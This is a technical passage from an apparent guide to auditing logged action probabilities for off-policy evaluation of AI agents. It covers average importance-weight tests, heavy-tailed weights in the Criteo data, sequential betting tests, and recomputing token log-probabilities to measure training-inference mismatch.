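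Always-pick targets can also miss errors that cancel across contexts. In the refund example, always escalating gives an average weight of 0.5 for refund requests and 1.5 for the rest, so the overall average is 1. Running the test on refund requests alone reveals the error. The policy being evaluated also belongs among the targets, because its average weight covers exactly the actions and contexts that its estimate depends on.

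The average weight can mislead if someone trained that policy on the same log. London and Joachims describe a flexible model that memorizes which logged actions turned out well and gives those a probability of 1 and the others 0. In the customer-service log, where about 97% of cases succeed whatever the agent does, such a policy would have an average weight near 2.9 even if the propensities were recorded correctly. Overfitting can also hide a fault, because a model trained to imitate the logged choices may reproduce the recorded propensities, and the average is then close to 1 whether or not they are correct. The reviewer can avoid both problems by choosing target policies before seeing the data, or by training on one part of the log and testing on another.

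### How often the tests are wrong

London and Joachims bound the error rates for a test that rejects the log when the average weight misses 1 by more than a fixed tolerance $\tau$. Let $K$ be the number of actions, $n$ the number of records and $\kappa$ the smallest probability with which the behavior policy chooses any available action. The probability of rejecting a correct log is at most

$$e^{-2\kappa^2 K^2 \tau^2 n} \ \text{ (uniform, low averages only)}, \qquad 2K e^{-2\kappa^2 \tau^2 n} \ \text{ (always-pick)}.$$

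The bounds on missing a fault have a similar form. If the behavior policy can choose only $b$ of the $K$ actions on average, the uniform test misses the fault with probability at most $e^{-2\kappa^2 (K - b - \tau K)^2 n}$. For the filter described above, the always-pick test's bound is $e^{-2\kappa^2 (s - \tau)^2 n}$, where $s$ is the larger of the two guaranteed shifts, $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon m/(1/\kappa - m)$, provided $\tau$ is smaller than both. All of these bounds fall exponentially as the log grows, but their exponents contain $\kappa^2$, so an action that is ten times rarer multiplies the required number of records by 100.

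With three actions, a smallest propensity of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the bounds require about 2,600 records for the uniform test and 32,000 for the always-pick test to guarantee a false alarm rate of 1%. The normal approximation gives about 450 for the uniform test. London and Joachims also note that a reviewer won't know $\kappa$ or $b$. For practical use, they recommend an approximate confidence interval from the normal distribution or from bootstrapping, in which the analyst repeatedly resamples the rows with replacement and measures how much the average varies.

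They tried this on synthetic data with 10 actions, where the nth action was 1/n as likely as the first. Each condition had 100 logs of 100,000 records each, and the 99% bootstrap intervals used 1,000 resamples. On correct logs, the uniform test raised far fewer false alarms than the always-pick test. The always-pick test's false alarm rate rose with the number of actions and fell with the number of records.

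In a second experiment, the behavior policy could not choose the rarest action in some records. Both tests almost always detected this when it affected at least 10% of the records, and always-pick was slightly more sensitive. In a third experiment, a filter blocked the most common action in some records while the log kept the old propensities. Both tests could again detect the fault when it affected few records, and always-pick did better.

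London and Joachims call incorrect propensities harder to detect than missing support, but the experiments placed the two faults on different actions, and the choice of action strongly affects how easy a fault is to detect. When propensities are recorded correctly in a log of this size, the average weight has a standard error of about 0.004 for the most common action and about 0.017 for the rarest. Blocking the most common action in 2% of records shifts its average weight by 4.5 standard errors, while blocking the rarest in 2% of records shifts its average by only 1.2. The simulated agent also had no contexts, and its rarest action had a probability of 0.034. The results are encouraging for an agent that chooses among a few actions, but they don't apply to one that writes free text.

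The always-pick test's extra false alarms are a multiple-testing problem. Suppose a reviewer tests three actions in each of 20 request types and rejects the log if any average is more than three standard errors from 1. If the 60 tests were independent, a perfect log would fail about 15% of the time. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 1%, each of the 60 averages may deviate from 1 by up to about 3.8 standard errors. The correction remains valid when the tests are related, as they are here because more of one action means fewer of another. It makes each test less sensitive, so testing a short list of targets chosen for good reasons is better than testing every combination the data allow.

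### A failed test with correct propensities

An average below 1 can have causes other than wrong propensities, the most important being missing support. London and Joachims show that with correct propensities, the uniform target's expected average weight is the average number of available actions divided by $K$. Suppose half of all requests are refund requests, which the customer-service agent can never escalate. It escalates the other half with probability 0.2, and the log records the propensities correctly. On average, 2.5 of the 3 actions are available, so the expected average weight is 0.83 for the uniform target and 0.5 for the target that always escalates.

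That is the same 0.5 as in the running example, where the propensities are wrong. Counting escalations distinguishes the two cases, if the log holds the propensity of escalation for every row. In both cases the recorded propensities sum to 100 over 1,000 requests, but the agent escalates about 100 times with missing support and about 50 times with the temperature error. Correcting the propensities can fix the problem in the log with the temperature error, but not in the one with missing support.

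Altered weights can also make the test meaningless. Analysts often clip importance weights at a maximum to reduce variance. In a correct log, clipping them at 5 lowers the average weight for a policy that always escalates from 1 to 0.5. Raising small propensities to a floor also lowers the average, and either change could offset a real error that raises it. Some estimators divide every weight by the average weight, which makes the new average 1 whether or not the log is correct. The reviewer should therefore run the test on the propensities as logged, without clipping or normalizing the weights.

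The average weight needs a correction if the log was deliberately subsampled. The advertising dataset in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, for example, keeps every impression that led to a click but only a random 10% of the others. The correction divides each row's weight by the probability of keeping that row, adds up the results, and divides the total by an estimate of the original number of rows. Suppose the customer-service team keeps all failures and 10% of successes, and that 4% of escalations and 3% of other cases fail. Of 10,000 requests, 1,279 remain, including 136 escalations. If the original record was correct, the uncorrected average weight for always escalating is 1.06, enough to fail the test in a large log. Counting each retained success ten times restores 1,000 escalations among 10,000 requests and an average of 1.

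### A passed test with wrong propensities

London and Joachims give an example of the opposite failure. The recorded propensities of three actions are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the executed ones are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. The ratios $q/p$ are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, so the uniform target's average weight is exactly 1 and will not expose the error, however much data is collected.

The estimate for that same uniform policy can still be wrong. Suppose the three actions fail 4%, 1% and 2% of the time. The true failure rate is 2.33%, but the weighted estimate is 1.83%, about a fifth too low. The general reason is that the bias has two parts:

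$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[r\left(\frac{q}{p} - 1\right)\right] = \mathbb{E}[r]\left(\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{q}{p}\right] - 1\right) + \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(r, \frac{q}{p}\right),$$

with all expectations under the target policy. The average-weight test checks only the first part. The covariance remains whenever the recorded propensities are too high for the actions or contexts that fail most often, and too low for the others. In this example the always-pick targets would expose the error at once, with averages of 0.5 and 1.5.

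No finite list of targets can catch every error, because each test checks an average over some group of rows, and errors that cancel within every group tested will pass. Free-text requests hardly ever repeat, so each context usually has one draw, which gives almost no information about the probability behind it. Saco therefore describes calibration as a way to find severe logging errors and implementation bugs, and adds that it cannot certify correct logging. Calibration also cannot validate the causal assumptions behind an estimate, such as the assumption that one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome.

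The tests are also uninformative if someone calculated the propensities from the logged actions. This can happen when the original system stored no probabilities and an analyst later filled the column with each action's share of the log. The arithmetic test then compares a count with itself. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, prove that the expected average weight is also 1 for any target policy that ignores context, even if the real system's choices depended on information missing from the log.

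Their synthetic example shows how much damage this can do. There are two actions and two groups of users, and the log does not record who belongs to which group. One action succeeds 70% of the time with everybody. The other always succeeds with the first group and never with the second. The behavior policy has access to group membership and usually chooses the better action for each user. If the groups are equally large and the policy chooses the worse action 10% of the time, the second action succeeds in 90% of its logged uses, because most of them are with the first group, but it would succeed in only 50% if used on everyone. In simulations with two million records, Jeunen and London found that the estimator ranked the wrong action higher unless the behavior policy was close to choosing at random.

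The same fault could go undetected in the customer-service log. If an analyst had counted escalations in the refund example and written 0.1 in every row, all the tests on the whole log would pass. Before treating a pass as evidence, the reviewer should find the code that wrote the propensity column and confirm that it ran before the action was drawn.

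## Long trajectories and rare actions: when the average weight misleads

The average-weight test can reject a correct log if the log is too short to contain the rare, large weights that the average depends on. *Imitation-Regularized Offline Learning* (Ma, Wang and Narayanaswamy, 2019) considers a behavior policy that takes a rare action 1% of the time. A log of 100 records has a 37% chance of not containing that action. If the target policy always takes the action, every weight in such a log is 0, so the average weight and the standard error calculated from the log are both 0. A reviewer applying the usual rule would therefore reject the log with no apparent uncertainty.

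Collecting more records solves the problem for a single rare action. Trajectories are harder because multiplying many ordinary step weights produces, on rare occasions, a very large product.

### Why the product usually falls short

A trajectory's weight is the product $W = w_1 w_2 \cdots w_T$, where $w_t$ is the importance weight of step $t$. If the recorded propensities are correct and support is full, each $w_t$ has an expected value of 1 given everything that happened before the action at step $t$ was drawn. Multiplying by one more step's weight therefore leaves the expected product unchanged, so $W$ has mean 1 for any $T$.

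Most trajectories nevertheless have weights far below 1. Suppose each step's weight is either 1.316 or 0.684, with equal probability, which gives a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.1. One high weight and one low weight multiply to 0.9, so a trajectory with 25 of each has a weight of $0.9^{25}$, or 0.07. Only 10% of 50-step trajectories have a weight above 1. More than half of the mean comes from the 1.6% of trajectories with weights of at least 13.5.

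The expected value of $W^2$ is $1.1^{50}$, or 117, so with 1,000 trajectories the average weight has a standard error of $\sqrt{116/1000}$, or 0.34. A typical log gives too small an estimate of this error. Weights of 186 or more contribute 14% of the mean but occur in fewer than one trajectory in 2,000, and a log of 1,000 trajectories has a 63% chance of containing none of them. The expected average weight in such a log is 0.86, and the standard error calculated from its own weights is about 0.13.

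A modest change of policy is enough to produce a step variance of 0.1. In the customer-service log, the recorded propensities are 70% for answering, 20% for looking things up and 10% for escalating. A target policy with probabilities of 57%, 25% and 18% has about this variance. With 100 steps per trajectory, the reviewer would need 1.4 million trajectories to bring the standard error down to 0.1. Han and Hu note that a few samples with large ratios can dominate such an average, which reduces the effective sample size. By the usual formula, the 1,000 trajectories in the example are equivalent to about 1,000/117, or 9, runs of the target policy.

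### The Criteo log

The Criteo advertising dataset from the previous section shows the same problem in real data. It covers more than 103 million impressions, each a display of one banner to one user, and a banner has between one and six slots. The system gave every candidate product a score and drew the product for the first slot with probability proportional to its score. It then removed that product and drew the next one from the rest. The propensity of the whole banner is the product of these draws' probabilities, so a five-slot banner resembles a short trajectory. If the system shows certain products a third as often as a uniform policy would, a one-slot banner with one of these products gets a weight of 3, and a five-slot banner filled with them gets a weight of roughly 243.

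Criteo kept only 10% of the unclicked impressions, so the study's average weights include a correction for subsampling. This correction gives the right mean but doesn't recover the lost precision, so the average is about as uncertain as one computed from a tenth as many impressions.

The test can also barely detect an error in the sampling rate. Suppose the customer-service team keeps all failures and believes it keeps 10% of successes, but actually keeps 12%. The corrected average weight for always escalating is 0.998, but the estimated failure rate is 3.4% instead of 4%. The reviewer should check the sampling rate against a count of the rows before sampling.

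The Criteo study evaluated a target policy that chooses uniformly among the available banners, and reported 99% margins based on the normal distribution. The last two columns give the policy's estimated clicks per 10,000 impressions, before and after division by the average weight.

| Slots | Average weight | Clicks, as estimated | Clicks, after division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 ± 0.012 | 48.0 | 48.8 |
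| 2 | 0.931 ± 0.048 | 39.6 | 42.5 |
| 3 | 0.860 ± 0.090 | 62.4 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 0.877 ± 0.389 | 90.3 | 103.0 |
| 5 | 0.373 ± 0.115 | 58.6 | 157.3 |
| 6 | 0.506 ± 0.066 | 48.2 | 95.2 |

On banners with five slots, which policy looks better depends on the estimator. Criteo's own system received 126 clicks per 10,000 impressions on those banners. The first estimate for the uniform policy is less than half that rate, and the second is well above it.

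The margins are misleading too. Only the four-slot interval includes 1, and it is by far the widest, probably because that sample happened to contain a few very large weights. The five-slot average is much further from 1, yet its interval is much narrower. We would expect this if the sample missed most of the large weights, since their absence lowers both the average and its apparent uncertainty.

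Ma and colleagues later examined the one-slot data, about 21 million rows, and attributed the large uncertainty to heavy tails. The probability of a weight above $w$ falls more slowly than $1/w^2$, which implies infinite variance and invalidates the normal intervals. With a finite variance, ten times the data reduces the error by a factor of about 3.2. They estimated a factor closer to 2 for this data, and clipping the weights brought it near 3.2.

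A single large weight can distort an estimate while barely changing the average weight. For the uniform policy, the original study's test split gave 44.7 ± 2.1 clicks per 10,000 impressions, while the training split gave 52.6 ± 18.7. Ma and colleagues trace the discrepancy to one observation with a weight of 49,000. If the training split holds a third of the rows, that split represents about 67 million original impressions, and one clicked row with that weight adds 7.3 clicks per 10,000 to the estimate but only 0.0007 to the average weight. A reviewer who checked only the average weight would have missed this row, so the largest weights should be checked separately.

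Heavy tails explain the pattern across slots well, but they don't rule out a logging fault. The one-slot interval also excludes 1, with the average of 0.982 almost four standard errors below it. The expected average would be the same if every recorded propensity were 1.8% too high. But a fault that lowered every slot's weight by 1.8% would give an average of about 0.91 over five slots, far above the observed 0.373, so it can't be the whole explanation. The average weight alone can't show whether such a fault contributed.

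The dataset's maintainers do not appear to have reported a fault in the propensities. Criteo AI Lab describes them as accurately logged in its release announcement, which warns that the data are easy to misuse but mentions no fault. Neither does AIcrowd's *NIPS '17 Workshop*, which describes a contest on the same data. (The contest files store the inverse of each propensity, so anyone who mistakes that column for the propensity will get the weights badly wrong.)

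Ma and colleagues found discrepancies when they reran the scripts supplied with the dataset. They also could not reproduce the logging policy from the published features. Their best simple imitation of it had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.40 from the recorded propensities (a perfect imitation would have 0), and a more complex model reduced this only to 0.35. They conclude that the system used information missing from the public files, and say they confirmed their hypotheses with the dataset's authors. Such missing information prevents outsiders from recomputing the propensities, but it doesn't make them wrong, because a correct weight has mean 1 given all the information the system had at the draw.

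### Averaging steps without multiplying them

An agent's log has an advantage over Criteo's banners if it stores a propensity for every step, because the reviewer can then average the step weights directly, each $w_t$ having a conditional mean of 1. In the earlier example, 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps contain 50,000 step weights, each with a variance of 0.1. Their average has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1/50{,}000}$, or 0.0014, compared with 0.34 for the average product.

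Steps within a trajectory depend on each other, since an early lookup changes everything the agent reads afterwards. This doesn't invalidate the standard error, because the deviations $w_t - 1$ are martingale differences, like those in Saco's calibration test. For an earlier step $s$ and a later step $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(w_s-1)(w_t-1)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(w_s-1)\,\mathbb{E}[w_t-1 \mid \text{history before } t]\big] = 0.$$

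The variances of the deviations therefore add.

The argument requires the reviewer to select steps using only information available before each action was drawn. For example, the reviewer can test all steps that follow a failed tool call. But testing only trajectories that ended in success can move the average weight away from 1 even if every propensity was recorded correctly, because success depends on the actions being tested.

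For text, the step can be a single token. The reviewer runs a second model on the logged text and divides that model's probability for each token by the recorded one. A uniform target over the whole vocabulary would be a poor choice because, with 100,000 possible tokens, a token with a recorded probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.00002, and the mean of 1 depends on tokens that hardly ever occur. A model similar to the logged one gives much steadier weights.

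Averaging the weights over all steps hides errors that cancel. If the expected per-step weight is 1.05 in the first half of each trajectory and 0.95 in the second, the average is 1, but the expected product over 50 steps is 0.94. Separate averages for early and late steps would reveal the error.

The test can also miss an error that is small at each step but large over a trajectory. An average within two standard errors of 1 is compatible with a true step mean of 1.0028 or 0.9972. Over 50 steps, these compound to errors of about 15% and −13%. To limit the error over whole trajectories, a reviewer therefore needs a stricter tolerance for the step average as trajectories get longer.

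The average step-level ratio can also miss errors in states the behavior policy rarely visits. Han and Hu point out that step-level ratios correct the choice of action in each state visited, but the states still come from the behavior policy. Suppose the recorded propensities are wrong only after two consecutive lookups. The customer-service agent rarely makes two in a row, so those steps barely affect the average, but a target policy that always looks things up twice would reach them every time. The reviewer should test such steps separately.

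Even when the step test shows that the propensities are probably correct, the estimate for the target policy still uses the product of the weights, which has enormous variance. A log can therefore have correctly recorded propensities and still be too small to evaluate a particular policy.

### Mixing the target with the recorded policy

For a single step, mixing the target policy with the recorded policy doesn't make recording errors easier to detect, because it shrinks the average weight's gap from 1 and its standard error by the same factor. Over a trajectory, the effect depends on when the mixing happens. If the mixed policy picks one of the two at random at the start and follows it throughout, the trajectory's weight is $1 + \epsilon(W-1)$, where $\epsilon$ is the probability of following the original target and $W$ is the trajectory's weight under that target. The gap and the standard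 error then both shrink by a factor of $\epsilon$, so errors are again no easier to detect.

If the target chooses again at every step, each step has weight $1 + \epsilon(w_t - 1)$, and the product of these weights varies much less. Suppose a logging fault lowers the mean step weight to 0.99, with 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps as before.

| Quantity averaged | Expected average with the fault | Standard error if the record is correct | Gap in standard errors |
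|---|---|---|---|
| Product of full step weights | 0.605 | 0.34 | 1.2 |
| Product of mixed step weights, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.951 | 0.0072 | 6.8 |
| Single step weights | 0.990 | 0.0014 | 7.1 |

When $\epsilon$ is small, the product is close to 1 plus $\epsilon$ times the sum of the step deviations, so the mixed test is almost the same as averaging steps. However, a good average for a mixed policy that departs from the recorded one in a tenth of its steps doesn't make the estimate for the full target policy more precise.

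### Changing policies and continuous monitoring

Some agents change while they collect data, because their developers update the model or the agent learns from its results. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) allows the behavior policy at each draw to depend on everything that happened before it. The weight must then use the propensity in force at that draw. The paper's methods for estimating outcomes assume that requests and outcomes don't depend on earlier actions, which is false for the steps of an agent's trajectory. The weights have a mean of 1 even without that assumption.

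A common shortcut is to record one propensity for the whole period. Suppose the agent escalates with probability 0.05 in the first half of the log and 0.2 in the second, and every row contains the average, 0.125. The average weight for always escalating is 1 overall, but 0.4 in the first half and 1.6 in the second, so the reviewer should also test each model version separately. Some learning algorithms, such as upper-confidence-bound algorithms, leave nothing to test because they choose a single action once the past is known. Waudby-Smith and colleagues exclude them but allow Thompson sampling, which chooses at random, though its probabilities can be hard to compute.

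A reviewer who checks the log every day needs a test that allows for repeated looks. Waudby-Smith and colleagues build intervals that are valid at all sample sizes simultaneously. If every outcome is set to 1, their method becomes a test of the weights, which works like a bet against the record. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, and after $n$ draws has

$$K_n = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_t(w_t-1)\big), \qquad 0 \le \lambda_t < 1.$$

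The stake $\lambda_t$ may depend on earlier draws but not on draw $t$. Each factor is the weight of a target mixed with the recorded policy, with $\lambda_t$ in place of $\epsilon$. If the record is correct, the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Rejecting the log when the capital reaches 100 therefore limits the false-alarm risk to at most 1%, however often the reviewer looks. Products of weights are usually small, which is harmless here because only a large product leads to rejection.

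In the customer-service log, the reviewer can bet that actions other than escalation occur more often than recorded. The target policy never escalates and otherwise follows the recorded proportions, so its weight is 1.11 for answers and lookups and 0 for escalations. With a stake of 0.5, each answer or lookup multiplies the capital by 1.056 and each escalation halves it. If the agent escalated 10% of the time, as recorded, these factors would average 1. It actually escalates 5% of the time, so the capital tends to grow and reaches 100 after about 280 records. A one-sided normal test with the same false alarm rate would have a 50% chance of detecting the fault with about 195 records, but only if the reviewer fixed that number in advance and ran the test once.

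A stake of 0.5 is the best choice for a halved propensity, which the reviewer would not know beforehand. Any stakes chosen from past data keep the false alarm guarantee, but poor ones delay detection. Waudby-Smith and colleagues say that no rule is best in every case and suggest one that, for this test, becomes

$$\lambda_t = \min\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}\, t\,\ln(1+t)}},\; c\right),$$

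where $\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}$ is a running estimate of the weights' variance and $c$ is a limit between about 1/4 and 3/4. Highly variable weights lead to smaller stakes.

Betting directly on an average below 1 is harder. The factor becomes $1-\lambda_t(w_t-1)$, and the guarantee fails if a large enough weight makes it negative. For a target that always escalates, the largest weight is 10, so any stake below 1/9 is safe. If the weights have no known upper limit, no positive stake is safe, because a weight large enough to make up the whole shortfall might not have occurred yet. To treat a low average like Criteo's as proof of a fault, the reviewer would need an upper limit on the weights, which in practice means a minimum propensity that the system enforced before each draw.

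## Recomputing the probabilities from the saved model

A reviewer who has the saved model can rerun it on each logged context and compare each token's new probability with the recorded one. The comparison also shows where in an output an error lies.

### The procedure

1. Load the exact weights that produced each row. If the agent's model changed twice during logging, the reviewer needs all three versions.
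2. Feed the model the logged token identifiers of the prompt and the output, not their text, which may tokenize differently.
3. Read the scores for each logged output token. One pass over the whole sequence gives scores for the next token at every position, so the scores for the tenth output token are at the position of the ninth.
4. Apply the logged decoding settings in the engine's own order, and rescale the surviving probabilities to sum to one. This step needs the scores of all possible tokens, since a change of temperature affects every probability.
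5. Subtract each token's recorded log-probability from the recomputed one. For an action made up of several tokens, add up the differences.

Let $m$ be the recomputed probability and $p$ the recorded one. The log-probability gap is $\delta = \log m - \log p$, and the ratio is $\rho = m/p$. In the customer-service log, the recorded propensities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 are the model's probabilities at a temperature of 1, but the agent sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Recomputing the probabilities at that temperature gives 0.814, 0.136 and 0.050, so the gap is 0.15 for answering, −0.39 for looking up and −0.68 for escalating.

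The saved weights must match the ones that ran in numerical precision as well as in version. Operators often quantize a model, which means storing its weights in 8 or 4 bits to make it faster. If a model ran in 4 bits and a reviewer loads the 16-bit original, the reviewer is checking the log against a different policy. In *QaRL*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied training systems that generate text with a quantized model and recompute its probabilities at full precision. The ratio between the two sets of probabilities drifted far from 1, especially in long responses, where quantization errors accumulate.

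Cut-offs need separate treatment. With a top-p of 0.9, the engine keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 0.9. Suppose the tokens ranked above the logged one add up to 0.8999 in the original run and 0.9001 in the recomputation. The engine could draw the logged token, but the recomputation gives it a probability of zero and a gap of minus infinity. One such token makes the average gap infinite, so the reviewer should leave these tokens out of the average and count them separately. A few tokens right at the cut-off are probably rounding noise, but tokens well beyond it suggest wrong settings.

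For a large log, a random sample of trajectories is enough to estimate the average gap. The reviewer should also recompute every row with a very large importance weight.

### Measuring the gap

Developers of training systems that generate text with one program and update the model with another already monitor this kind of gap. Yingru Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, describes the statistics that verl, a library for such training, reports. A companion document, *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (2025), derives them. In the notation used here, the main ones are:

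| Statistic | Formula | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean gap | mean of $\delta$ | Errors in one direction, which compound over an output |
| Mean absolute gap | mean of $\lvert\delta\rvert$ | The typical disagreement, whatever its direction |
| Largest gap | maximum of $\lvert\delta\rvert$ | A single badly wrong token |
| Log-perplexity difference | mean of $\delta$ within each output, then across outputs | Outputs that are off as a whole, with short and long ones counting equally |
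| Direct KL estimator (K1) | mean of $-\delta$ | The same as the signed mean gap, with the sign reversed |
| K3 estimator | mean of $\rho - 1 - \delta$ | Errors in either direction, which cannot cancel |
| Chi-squared measure | mean of $\rho^2$, minus 1 | A few tokens whose recomputed probability is far above the recorded one |

An output's perplexity is the exponential of its average negative token log-probability. K1 and K3 both estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the recomputed policy from the recorded one, if the engine sampled from the recorded probabilities. When the recorded and recomputed log-probabilities are close, K3 is about half their mean squared difference.

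Three invented outputs of 500 tokens show why the reviewer needs more than one of these numbers.

| | Every gap is −0.01 | Half are +0.1, half −0.1 | One gap is −5, the rest 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean gap | −0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Largest gap | 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 |
| K3 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Chi-squared measure | −0.020 | 0.020 | −0.002 |
| Recomputed probability of the output, divided by recorded | 1/148 | 1 | 1/148 |

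The first and last outputs have the same signed mean, absolute mean and perplexity difference, but one has a small error everywhere and the other has a large error in one place. The largest gap and K3 differ between these two outputs. In the middle output, the typical disagreement is ten times as large, yet the signed mean is zero.

The chi-squared measure is negative for two of these outputs, although Yingru Li describes it as always non-negative. Its expected value is non-negative if the record is correct and support is full, so a value more negative than chance would explain points to a wrong record or missing support.

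Statistics with the same name can differ between programs. In verl, a positive log-perplexity difference means that the recomputed probabilities are higher, but in swift, another training framework, it means that they are lower, according to its *Training-Inference-Mismatch* documentation. To compute the chi-squared measure for whole outputs, verl multiplies each output's token ratios, while swift takes their geometric mean. If every gap in a 500-token output is 0.01, verl's version gives about 22,000 and swift's gives 0.02.

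A reviewer who takes these statistics from a training run's own records should also check which model they refer to. In verl's bypass mode, they compare the recorded probabilities with those of the model currently in training, so the difference includes the effect of all training since the model generated the text.

### Setting a tolerance

The example code in Yingru Li's guide in the verl documentation prints a warning if the average ratio is below 0.5 or above 2.0, if the direct KL estimate is more than 0.1 from zero, or if the token-level chi-squared measure exceeds 1.0. The faulty customer-service log passes all three checks, with values of 1.06, −0.035 and 0.17, even though the fault halves the estimated failure rate of "always escalate".

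The companion document has tighter limits for excluding outputs from training. It gives 0.001 to 0.01 as a typical maximum for K3, and 0.999 to 1.001 as typical bounds for the geometric mean of an output's ratios. Every row of the customer-service log would fail both. These limits help keep training stable, but a log that meets them can still be too inaccurate for off-policy evaluation. For example, a geometric mean of 1.001 changes the probability of a 500-token output by a factor of 1.65.

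The reviewer instead needs to know how large a gap the arithmetic alone can produce with this model and these engines. That takes three runs on the same sample of logged outputs:

1. Score the outputs with the original engine, using the logged weights and settings.
2. Score them again with the same engine, but in batches of a different size.
3. Score them with the second engine, if the recomputation will use one.

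The gap between the first two runs is the original engine's own noise, and the gap between the first and third is the noise between the engines. Neither comparison uses the recorded propensities, so a faulty record can't widen the tolerance. If the reviewer instead treated the usual gap between recorded and recomputed propensities as normal, a fault that affected every row would go undetected.

The same engine can compute different probabilities for the same input because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), which introduced the VeXact engine, describes two ways this happens. Some routines add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. Others give identical results for identical batches but change the order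 when the batch size changes. Two runs with the same batches could therefore show no noise, even though the agent served its requests in batches of many sizes.

Scoring a finished output also differs from generating it, because generating one token at a time performs the operations in a different order from processing the whole text at once (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Precision*). To include this effect, the reviewer can cut a logged output just before a token, then have the original engine generate one token from there and return the log-probabilities.

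The reviewer can then set a limit for each statistic, for example the 99th percentile of its values across all outputs in the noise comparison. About 1% of the outputs in a correct log should exceed that limit, so 10 in 1,000 would be normal and 40 would not. The largest gap tends to grow with the number of tokens examined, so its limit should come from a sample with the same number of tokens.

A gap within the tolerance could be numerical noise, but it can still distort the importance weight. Over 500 tokens, a signed mean gap of 0.0002 changes the weight by about 10%. If the noise alone is that large, recomputation can't confirm the weights to within 10%.

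### How far two engines disagree

The VeXact study measured these gaps while training Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. vLLM generated the text, and a separate training program recomputed its probabilities from the same weights. The mean absolute gap in each batch was small, but the largest gaps were near 1.0. These are described as log-probability gaps in the figure caption but as differences in probability in the main text. The log-probability reading seems more likely, since the figure plots $\lvert\delta\rvert$. On that reading, the two programs' probabilities for those tokens differed by a factor of about 2.7. Since both programs used the same weights, one gap of this size between two engines is not evidence of a recording fault.

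The study also gives an example from the larger Qwen3-8B in which the programs gave the highest probability to different tokens. After "The problem states", vLLM chose "that", while the training program gave a probability of 0.56 to a colon followed by a line break.

VeXact is a reference engine that removes these differences by using the same model code and low-level routines as the training program and by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The two programs' log-probabilities then agree to the last bit. If an agent's log came from such an engine and the reviewer recomputed it with the matching program, the tolerance would be zero and any gap would be a fault. But exact agreement roughly halves the speed on average, according to earlier work cited by Gu and colleagues, and most logs will come from ordinary engines.

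The VeXact study also found that signed gaps can cancel in a batch average. In one run, the average K1 was lower than in the exact reference run because positive and negative token values offset each other. That K1 compared an updated model with its earlier version, rather than recomputed probabilities with recorded ones, but signed gaps can cancel in the same way in both comparisons. A check that uses the signed mean therefore also needs the absolute gap or K3.

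In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Yu, Zhao and colleagues examined where the disagreement arises. They loaded the same weights into vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, both at 16-bit precision, and compared dense models, which use all their weights for every token, with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, or experts.

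They measured the gap in log-odds, $\varepsilon = \log\frac{m}{1-m} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, for about 12 million tokens per model.

| Log-odds gap | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Share of tokens with a gap above 1 | 0.028% | 1.13% |
| Largest gap | 2.1 | 19.4 |

One reason for the difference is that a tiny rounding error can send a token to a different expert. At 6,000 sampled positions in the mixture-of-experts model, the two engines chose different experts in 3.7 of the 24 layers on average. The spread of the gaps was wider when the engines disagreed in more layers. But even where they agreed in all 24, the spread was about three times that of the dense model. Yu and colleagues conclude that routing amplifies the mismatch but isn't its only source. Disagreements earlier in the text may explain some of the rest, but their data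 could not isolate that effect.

Their other main finding affects how a reviewer should set the tolerance. The ratio depends on the log-odds gap and on the model's confidence in the token:

$$\rho - 1 = (1-m)\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1).$$

A log-odds gap of 0.3 raises the ratio to 1.24 if the recomputed probability is 0.3, but only to 1.0003 if it is 0.999. In the mixture-of-experts model, the typical log-probability gap fell from 0.115 for tokens with a probability below 0.5 to 0.00001 for tokens above 0.999, while the typical log-odds gap varied by less than a factor of two. A single limit on $\delta$ would therefore be too strict for uncertain tokens and far too loose for confident ones. The reviewer can instead set a separate limit for each range of probabilities, or one limit on the log-odds gap. The log-odds limit fails very close to a probability of 1, where most of the gap comes from rounding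 in the stored values.

Noise measured on one version of a model may not apply to the next. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and found that the mismatch between engines grew during training, rising sharply at about the point where accuracy collapsed. A smaller learning rate kept the mismatch smaller, which suggests that the weights affect how much rounding matters. The reviewer should therefore measure the noise on the checkpoint that produced the log.

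The chi-squared measure can be very large for such a checkpoint. Yu and colleagues used a trained mixture-of-experts model to score about 511,000 tokens of text from an earlier snapshot. With the same weights in both engines, the mean squared ratio exceeded 20 among tokens whose probability did not round to 1. Tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance. verl's chi-squared limit of 1.0 would raise an alarm for such a model even if the probabilities were recorded correctly.

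### What carries over from training to a log

In training research, the generating engine's probability is the correct propensity, because that engine drew the token. If another engine gives a different probability, the recomputed value is wrong, and replacing the recorded value with it would make the log less accurate. Yingru Li describes a similar and common mistake in training code, treating the training program's probabilities as those of the policy that generated the text.

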